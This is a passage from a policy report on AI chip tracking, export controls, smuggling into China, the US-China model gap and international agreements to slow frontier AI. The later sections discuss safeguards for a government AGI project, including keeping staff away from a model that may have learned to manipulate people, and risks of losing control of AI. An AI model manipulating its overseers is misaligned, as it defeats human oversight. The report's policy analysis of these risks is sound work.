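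A smuggler with a few dozen chips could probably avoid detection, but a large data centre would find it harder because it would have to fake the location of thousands of chips, repeatedly and without a mistake. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, an article in favour of compulsory tracking, makes this argument but accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a check that caught only large operations would still cover the ones that matter most.

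### Knowing where is not knowing who

If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, every chip will pass a location test. The test measures signal delay, which can't show who a data centre's customers are, and the BIS rule of November 2026 depends on that. It also can't show whether the chips are training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or designing a weapon.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, and comparing each customer's stated purpose with its known business. For example, a small online shop renting 20,000 chips would be suspicious. They rate the audits as moderately effective and the comparison as weak. A customer can still rent through a company with a more plausible business.

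Knowing a chip's location is also less useful when the government allows sales to China. If BIS has licensed an H200 for a buyer in Shenzhen, it should expect a signal from Shenzhen. The remaining danger is that the buyer gives the Chinese military the chip or access to it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, which he thought it might soon stop doing. The sales ban now before Congress would make tracking more useful for Blackwell chips, but not for licensed H200s.

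### What Nvidia has introduced

Nvidia has changed its position on chip smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

Three days before the hearing, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" based outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it had introduced in 2025. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

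Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia had apparently already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, judging by the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If these were all Blackwells, they would have about as much computing power as 240,000 H100s, or roughly 2 per cent of the Nvidia computing power that existed at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement begins, which chips it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. Voltgrid News reports that, according to Nvidia, the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. This excludes the H100, although researchers have demonstrated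 a basic delay check on one.

The new requirement also applies to the companies that are easiest to reach. A neocloud that wants Nvidia's next chips has a reason to install the tool, but a smuggler who has bought servers from a reseller does not. Nvidia could still use the tool to notice when a registered customer's chips stop reporting, and it says it will continue to inspect customers' sites. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

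### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement instead of a condition of doing business with Nvidia. It is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress may pass this month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions.

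That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with existing techniques. If the defence bill keeps that deadline and the president signs it in December 2026, Commerce must impose the requirement by December 2027 at the latest.

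The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and a weak choice could satisfy the law but change very little. The department could require the delay method, or only periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows the date can hide violations beforehand. The Super Micro case suggests that she is right to worry.

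An earlier draft published by the House Rules Committee would require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they get credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been tampered with. A separate proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling to BIS.

The Act would require tracking only for chips that go abroad. Most AI compute is in the United States, so most of it would remain untracked. The Act would help BIS enforce export controls, but a government that wanted to pool American chips would need a separate inventory.

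### Is it technically feasible?

The chip industry has argued that Congress is moving too fast. In July 2025, when the bill would have taken effect within 180 days, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full study of their feasibility first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

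Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia was much more confident in private. In an interview with MIT Technology Review in November 2026, he recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

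Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but other evidence supports it. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show the necessary key is already in its processors. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, explains in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that he does not expect the update to be much work. IAPS estimates that the update could take as little as six months, whereas major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Nvidia already requires its own customers to check location, so it would be hard for Nvidia to argue that doing so is impossible.

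The industry has a stronger case when it calls chip tracking "untested". Nobody has run the delay method across millions of chips against smugglers who are trying to defeat it, and a high rate of false alarms could overwhelm an agency as small as BIS. These are reasons to start in a few high-risk countries and to treat a failed check as grounds for an inspection, not proof of a crime.

### Back doors, privacy and cost

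China has complained that tracked chips could be a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to get into or control a device. The regulator referred to calls in the US Congress for chip tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

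A location check needs no access to the owner's data and no control over the chip, which just signs a number and returns it to the landmark. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, points out that the bill also rules out any reading that would require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

A foreign buyer might still worry that stricter controls will follow. IAPS discusses chips that would shut down or slow down if their location could not be verified, and the *5G CATS* proposal would build such enforcement into separate hardware. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. China's complaint describes the delay method poorly, but it is a reasonable guess about what some American policymakers would like to add.

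Chip tracking has a modest effect on privacy. A landmark's check reveals that a chip is switched on and roughly where it is. Checks across a whole fleet would reveal the size and growth of a company's data centres, which many companies keep secret. Sending the results to an independent auditor instead of the US government might reassure some buyers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a legal mandate would make American technology look like an arm of the US government.

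Cost is the least convincing objection to chip tracking. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, the largest network would cost $12.50 per chip each year, a tiny fraction of the price of an H100.

Lost sales could cost far more if distrustful buyers turned to Huawei, but there is little sign of this so far. Companies still applied to sell millions of AI chips to China in the year after the Chinese government raised its concerns, and its import restrictions have probably done more than fear of tracking to keep those chips out.

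## How much have export controls slowed Chinese AI?

US export controls have deprived Chinese developers of a great deal of compute, but have probably slowed their progress by only a few months. Nobody can measure the delay directly, because it depends on what Chinese companies would have built with the chips they never got.

Debates about the controls tend to merge three questions: how much compute China lacks because of them, how far Chinese models trail American ones, and how much of that gap the controls caused. Researchers can roughly estimate the compute shortfall from sales figures, customs records and licence applications, and they can test the gap between models by giving both the same tasks. How much of the gap the controls caused is the hardest question, since a Chinese developer may also trail because it has less money or started later. The best evidence is what Chinese companies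 bought before the rules tightened, what they say is holding them back, and how much compute usually affects a model's performance.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI has published two estimates of China's share. One, just over 5 per cent, covers chips that Chinese companies legally own, including Huawei's and those that Nvidia and AMD designed to satisfy US rules. *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate the share of compute that has ended up in China since 2022, at about 10 per cent. Chinese import records can include smuggled servers, which probably explains part of the difference.

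A simple count of chips greatly overstates China's computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. That would give China almost a quarter of the two countries' total. But 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s or similar models. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's speed, so together they have the computing power of only about 280,000 H100s.

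Estimating the shortfall requires guessing what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other restricted destinations had recently brought in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Licence applications suggest a similar share. If the 3.4 million chips that companies applied to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026 were all H200s, they would equal about a fifth of the computing power added worldwide in those months.

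China might therefore have had about 20 per cent of the world's compute without the controls. This estimate could be too high, because American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for chips out of their other businesses.

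Beijing's own restrictions on buying the H20 and H200 also account for part of the shortfall.

### What limits Huawei

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei plans much better chips by 2030, but US controls restrict its main ways of increasing output. Without foreign memory, its production could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

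Huawei's output could still grow in that case. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 6.25 times as large after two years, and one per cent of that is about one and a half times what Huawei makes now. That growth would be far too slow for Huawei to catch up.

High-bandwidth memory is the hardest part for Huawei to get. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024, and no Chinese company was yet making it in volume in November 2026 (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei ships chips with Huawei-branded memory but does not say who makes it. In early December it presented a new chip, the Ascend 960DT, and asked prospective customers to bring their own memory (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*), which strongly suggests that Huawei does not have enough memory for its processors.

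Huawei's engineers are working on a way round the shortage. In February 2027 they will describe a memory design with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, the latest international standard. The speed of a memory stack is the number of lines multiplied by the speed of each line. HBM4 has 2,048 lines at 8 gigabits a second, or about 2,000 gigabytes a second in total. Huawei's design could match that with lines half as fast, so it might work with less advanced memory. But a manufacturer would have to bond five whole wafers on top of one another with very few defects, and a conference paper does not show that anyone can do this cheaply or in large numbers.

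Besides the difficulty with memory, *China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li 2026) describes limits in advanced packaging and in the links between chips.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has made up some of the shortfall. In an early study, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips provided 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

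Newer figures are higher, partly because they cover several years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000, so the bottom of the range is much better supported than the top.

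Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by this much. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, or fewer after subtracting the cost of the servers' other parts.

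Some purchases are barely hidden. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid about $1.7 million, or $30,000 a chip, which is roughly the ordinary price of an H100. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials.

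In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A Texas firm and its owner pleaded guilty. The case involved only about 5,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled. A larger operation might escape inspectors for longer by using dummy servers, as in the alleged Super Micro conspiracy.

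Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours, Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

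Huang gave no figure for the smuggling, and Nvidia may not have a good one. In its 2025 financial year the company billed 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent of its goods there, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Most of the difference reflects ordinary central billing by multinational companies, but it also means that Nvidia's published sales by country showed little about where the chips went.

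### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful official estimate is eight months. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, which in April 2026 tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the method, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit different exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

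p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed most like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

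In DeepSeek's own tests, its model matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model for public tests, even unintentionally, and on easy tests the best models can't score much higher than the others. The gap of 2.7 per cent that The Next Web reports from Stanford's AI Index therefore doesn't mean that China has almost caught up.

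Epoch AI reaches a similar result with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap may have narrowed in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking based on users' preferences. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead had collapsed. But users' preferences are a poor test of difficult work, and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 46 on one index, still 11 or 12 points behind the leaders. On another index, it matched one proprietary American model 93 days after that model's release, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

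Two other estimates of the lag in 2026 are about four months. Epoch AI found that the best open models were that far behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but the comparison is not strictly between countries. A Mozilla report gives about the same figure for Chinese open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

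These figures all measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap could be longer if chips are becoming a tighter limit. The backward-looking gap jumps whenever either side releases a model, and it leaves out unreleased models. A backward-looking gap of three to eight months fits the 2026 evidence reasonably well.

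### Why the models are closer than the chips

China is much further behind in compute than in the performance of its finished models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is less than GPT-4 used two and a half years earlier, yet Qwen3-Max scores far higher on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, came within about two points of it using less than a hundredth of the training compute. That gap is small compared with the roughly eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

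Better algorithms explain part of this. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). At that rate, a developer needs about 55 per cent of the original compute seven months after an American release, and an eighth after two years. Researchers publish some of these improvements and take others with them when they change jobs. Followers also avoid many experiments because they already know that a goal is possible.

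Chinese developers can also rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. Of about 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, some 9 million were available on the commercial market, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows what share of these Chinese customers use. If it were a tenth, they would have another 900,000 H100e, almost as much compute as Chinese companies legally own. At Huang's hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November 2026 rule should make such rentals harder, but it came too late to affect the models released so far.

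A third route is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save much of the trial and error by which the stronger model learned to solve the problems.

Training a model on another model's answers takes very little compute. Suppose a developer collects 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), or 20 billion tokens in total. At $4.50 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5.4 mini in CAISI's comparison, the answers would cost $90,000. Answers from a top model would cost several times more. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights at a time, so one pass through the answers would take 6 × 104 billion × 20 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²² operations (FLOP). That is 0.3 per cent of the compute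 that went into Kimi K2 Thinking.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The dispute had been growing since at least July, when the success of Chinese models brought accusations of intellectual property theft and new threats from the Trump administration, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

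In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point, because American developers use it too and no law forbids it as such, although OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using it to build competing models in their terms of service. One US official told Reuters in November that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which better fits the evidence on algorithms and rented chips.

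Distillation helps a follower more than a leader. A Chinese company can copy an American model's answers only after that model exists, and it still needs chips to train a large model of its own and to serve customers.

### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they will eventually undermine their own purpose. When Chinese customers buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia, Huawei gains revenue, experience and programmers who know its software. China could therefore end up with a complete chip industry that the United States has no way to restrict.

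There is some evidence that export controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. China is also putting close to $100 billion into semiconductors through a state fund, as Egan notes. But China set up that fund in 2014, eight years before the first US controls on AI chips, so it clearly already wanted its own industry.

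The main reply is that extra demand cannot help Huawei much if it cannot make more chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies manufacturing as one bottleneck, because controls on chipmaking machines raise the cost of large-scale production. Software is another, because the tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. Developers in China will therefore probably prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

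Critics are right that controls on finished chips give Huawei customers, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips it can deliver to them. So far the limits on supply seem to matter more, because Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's and that share may fall. The extra demand could come to matter more if a Chinese firm learns to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. In that case, the controls would have given the United States several years of advantage but also a stronger competitor later.

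### The delay in months

Chinese developers say that the controls hurt them. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that limits on computing could push the Chinese developer Z.AI's next model from November into 2027. Moonshot's interval between releases could stretch from six months to a year or more. If that happens, the delay will be larger than past gaps suggest.

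A rough calculation can put a number on the effect up to now. Suppose a Chinese developer would have had m times as much compute without the controls. It can make up the difference in two ways, by getting more chips and by waiting for better algorithms. If its compute grows g-fold each year and algorithms become a times as efficient, then:

delay in years = ln(m) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

If efficiency doubles every eight months, it grows each year by a factor of a = 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. The table starts from the guess that China would have had 20 per cent of the world's compute. It compares a developer whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the world total, with one that keeps up with the fivefold annual growth of frontier training runs.

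| Compute that China actually has | Share of world total | m | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay if it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally owned chips only | 5% | 4 | 8.5 months | 6.3 months |
| With smuggled chips (median) | 8% | 2.5 | 5.6 months | 4.2 months |
| With smuggled chips and 1 million H100e rented abroad | 13% | 1.5 | 2.5 months | 1.8 months |

The top row is too pessimistic about China because it leaves out smuggled chips, which certainly exist. The other two rows suggest that the controls have delayed the best Chinese models by about two to six months, with four months as a reasonable middle estimate. This would be about half or more of the present gap, and smaller budgets and a later start could account for the rest.

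The range is uncertain because it depends heavily on the guess of 20 per cent and on the amount of rented compute, which nobody outside the industry knows. Distillation would shorten the true delay, because it lets a developer gain ability without much compute of its own. A shortage of chips for experiments would lengthen it by slowing the search for better algorithms. A true delay of one month or nine months would not be very surprising, but a delay of several years would be, because Chinese developers have kept releasing models that match American ones less than a year old.

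## Could pooled or tracked chips be used to slow AI development?

If a government pooled its country's chips, it could fairly easily stop frontier AI work there. Slowing AI development in other countries would be much harder, because their governments would have to accept a limit and let outsiders check their chips, including millions sold before anyone tracked them.

A footnote in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how pooling chips could slow AI development. If the US government used the Defense Production Act to claim most of the country's AI chips for one project, nobody else would have enough for a frontier training run. This would almost ban private frontier development, so if the project stopped, frontier development in the US would stop too. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people dispute whether the Act allows this.

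### Can a leader afford to stop?

Forethought sets out an argument that developing AI faster now could let the United States slow down later. The most dangerous period may come after AI matches people but before it far surpasses them, and safety research would be especially valuable then. A developer with a long lead can stop at that point, which is hard to do with a rival close behind.

By the estimates given earlier, the best American models are three to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Pooling five developers' chips might add the equivalent of four or five months of progress. If China did not react, the United States could then pause for roughly seven to 13 months before China caught up. Without pooling, a US pause might last about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,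 2025), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

Whether a year is enough depends on how hard it is to make such systems safe. Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too short, and want governments to prepare for decades. On their view, a longer lead is of little use.

The leader would also have to know how long its lead was. Published estimates cover only released models, so a government that paused because it believed it was eight months ahead could actually be only three months ahead. Tracking would help a little, because a government that knew how many chips China had could estimate the maximum size of China's training runs, but it would learn nothing about China's algorithms.

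The leader would then have to be willing to use up its lead by slowing down. Forethought warns that this would be politically hard for a government that had merged its companies to beat China. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in a race would accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

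The lead could disappear overnight if a model were stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that American developers could keep out a rival superpower. Doing so could take years, and developers would probably have to exclude their Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most US AI companies. A pause might increase the risk of theft, because spies would have longer to steal a model that was still the best in the world. China might not catch up immediately, because it would have fewer chips on which to run and improve a stolen model, but a plan that relies on a lead of several months may not work if theft shortens that lead by much.

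### A project that can stop itself

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts about how a single government project could limit its own dangers, without taking a position on whether there should be one. The project's leaders should keep the option of giving up the race if they find evidence that nobody can build AGI safely in time.

Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. In 2025, OpenAI's safety policy required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

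A pooled project would reach these thresholds quickly. The 400-fold increase from Grok 4 to the run that Berg and Ho describe equals more than eight doublings, or more than three sixfold steps. If the researchers had to stop and test at each threshold, the project would lose some of the time it had gained by pooling.

Any member of the technical staff could ask a designated colleague to halt a training run, and the colleague would have to comply. That colleague would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have an hour to justify the halt, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, and suggests the alternative of allowing staff only to request a pause. The president could also order a halt, but could not carry it out remotely, because the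 data centres would have no outside connection.

A board of civilian experts would decide whether work could continue, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. By contrast, the Energy Department may reject recommendations from the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. The researchers would have to show that a model was safe before training it, using it inside the project, or giving it access to more systems or data. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to prove this for very advanced models by the time it is possible to train them, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

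A single project could follow a strict rule without falling behind a less careful American company. Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its safeguards if such a competitor overtook it. But China would still be competing, and the president, who would probably nominate the board, would be under the most pressure to win. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore also wants a separate team, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, to develop ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement. This team would need less secrecy than the main project, so it could work with foreign researchers.

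### What could states agree on?

The best-known international plans all start from chips, but they differ greatly in what they would forbid.

| Plan | Threshold | Who inspects | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Extra scrutiny of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure meant to rise | National regulators and a new international agency | The state may not import advanced chips until it complies |
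| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²²; more than 16 H100e together only at declared sites | A new technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | Closer monitoring, sanctions or loss of chips, then sabotage or military force |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy | No number; states judge whether a rival is seeking dominance | Export control officers for chips, mainly spies for rival projects | Penalties and loss of supply for smugglers, sabotage for rival states |

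Belfield borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. To import large numbers of advanced chips, a state would have to regulate its frontier developers, and an International AI Agency would check that it did. Chip tracking would come first, and reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register. Auditors would check chips at random, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that had gone missing.

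The agreement would let a state with certified rules train an AI model as large as its regulator allowed, so development would slow only where regulators refused permission or took time over their tests. Belfield expects the agency to begin with US allies and without China. He argues that China would at least have a way to regain access to the best chips, which the 2024 export controls did not offer. But the United States has since begun licensing H200 exports to China without demanding such regulation in return, so it has less to bargain with.

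Scher and colleagues want to halt large AI training runs. They would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used. Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Big data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. States would have 120 days to find and register every cluster. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve it in writing.

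A state that came under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. If the agreement's Executive Council ordered an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it would need consensus to order an inspection or declare a breach. As drafted, either country could block action against itself.

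The other country would still have its own intelligence services, and the draft would permit "Protective Actions" against anyone close to building superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. So between two nuclear powers, the agreement would ultimately depend on threats. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it did not exist in 2025, and suggest that countries start by setting up hotlines and declaring where their large data centres are.

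Hendrycks and colleagues think threats between states would do the most to slow AI development. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and a national project in the desert because rivals would see it by satellite and attack it. They predict that states will sabotage any project that seems likely to give its owner control over everyone else. A rival would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training run, then openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre, and only then fire missiles at it. If every state expects this, none should dare to start such a project, which would delay superintelligence without a treaty.

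They would aim the chip controls mostly at terrorists and small hostile states, and hope China would join in, much as Washington and Moscow guarded enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the buyer and any planned resale. Officials would visit data centres, install cameras that reveal tampering, and confirm that old chips had been disposed of. New firmware could make a chip shut down in the wrong country.

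This strategy has no numerical limit, which makes it flexible but also dangerous, because a government can't be sure how much progress a rival will tolerate. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for sabotage. But a country might also mistake a warning for an ordinary failure, or blame a rival for a fault in its own software. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear beforehand and put large data centres far from cities.

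### Chips already sold and secret sites

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and no government had a full register of them. Belfield argues that stockpiles lose their value within a few years, sometimes months, as better chips appear. This argument is strong if the aim is to keep a state away from the frontier, but weak if the aim is to enforce a fixed limit, because an H100 sold in 2023 will do the same arithmetic in 2028 if it still works. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect owners to replace their chips as faster ones appear, and say each new generation could have stronger security built in.

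Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, even if they are a small share of the total. Missing 1 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 would have left 200,000 H100e unaccounted for. Smugglers had probably taken about three times that many into China by then.

The draft gives rough guesses of how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The times below are for chips assumed to run at 40 per cent of their rated 8-bit speed.

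| Hidden cluster | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Easy | 3.5 hours | 73 days |
| 10,000 H100e | Probably easy | 35 hours | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100e | Unclear | 15 days | 20 years |
| 100 H100e | Perhaps quite hard | 5 months | 200 years |

A cheater with 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in about two weeks, but computing power alone would not bring it close to the frontier. Matching Grok 4's training run in a few months would take about 100,000 chips and over 100 megawatts of power, which would be hard to hide.

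Finding a covert project is not impossible, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests studying suppliers' records and infrared satellite images, and checking building plans for hidden rooms, but notes that an underwater site or one with very good secrecy would be hard to find this way. Investigators could also trace the money, or keep track of the hundreds to thousands of people with the necessary skills, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods, some of them for finding covert projects, and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

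The hardest case is a government that hides chips from its own official search. To detect this, Scher and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers, whom other members of the agreement would protect and offer asylum. In 2025 they thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, which is one reason they want an agreement soon.

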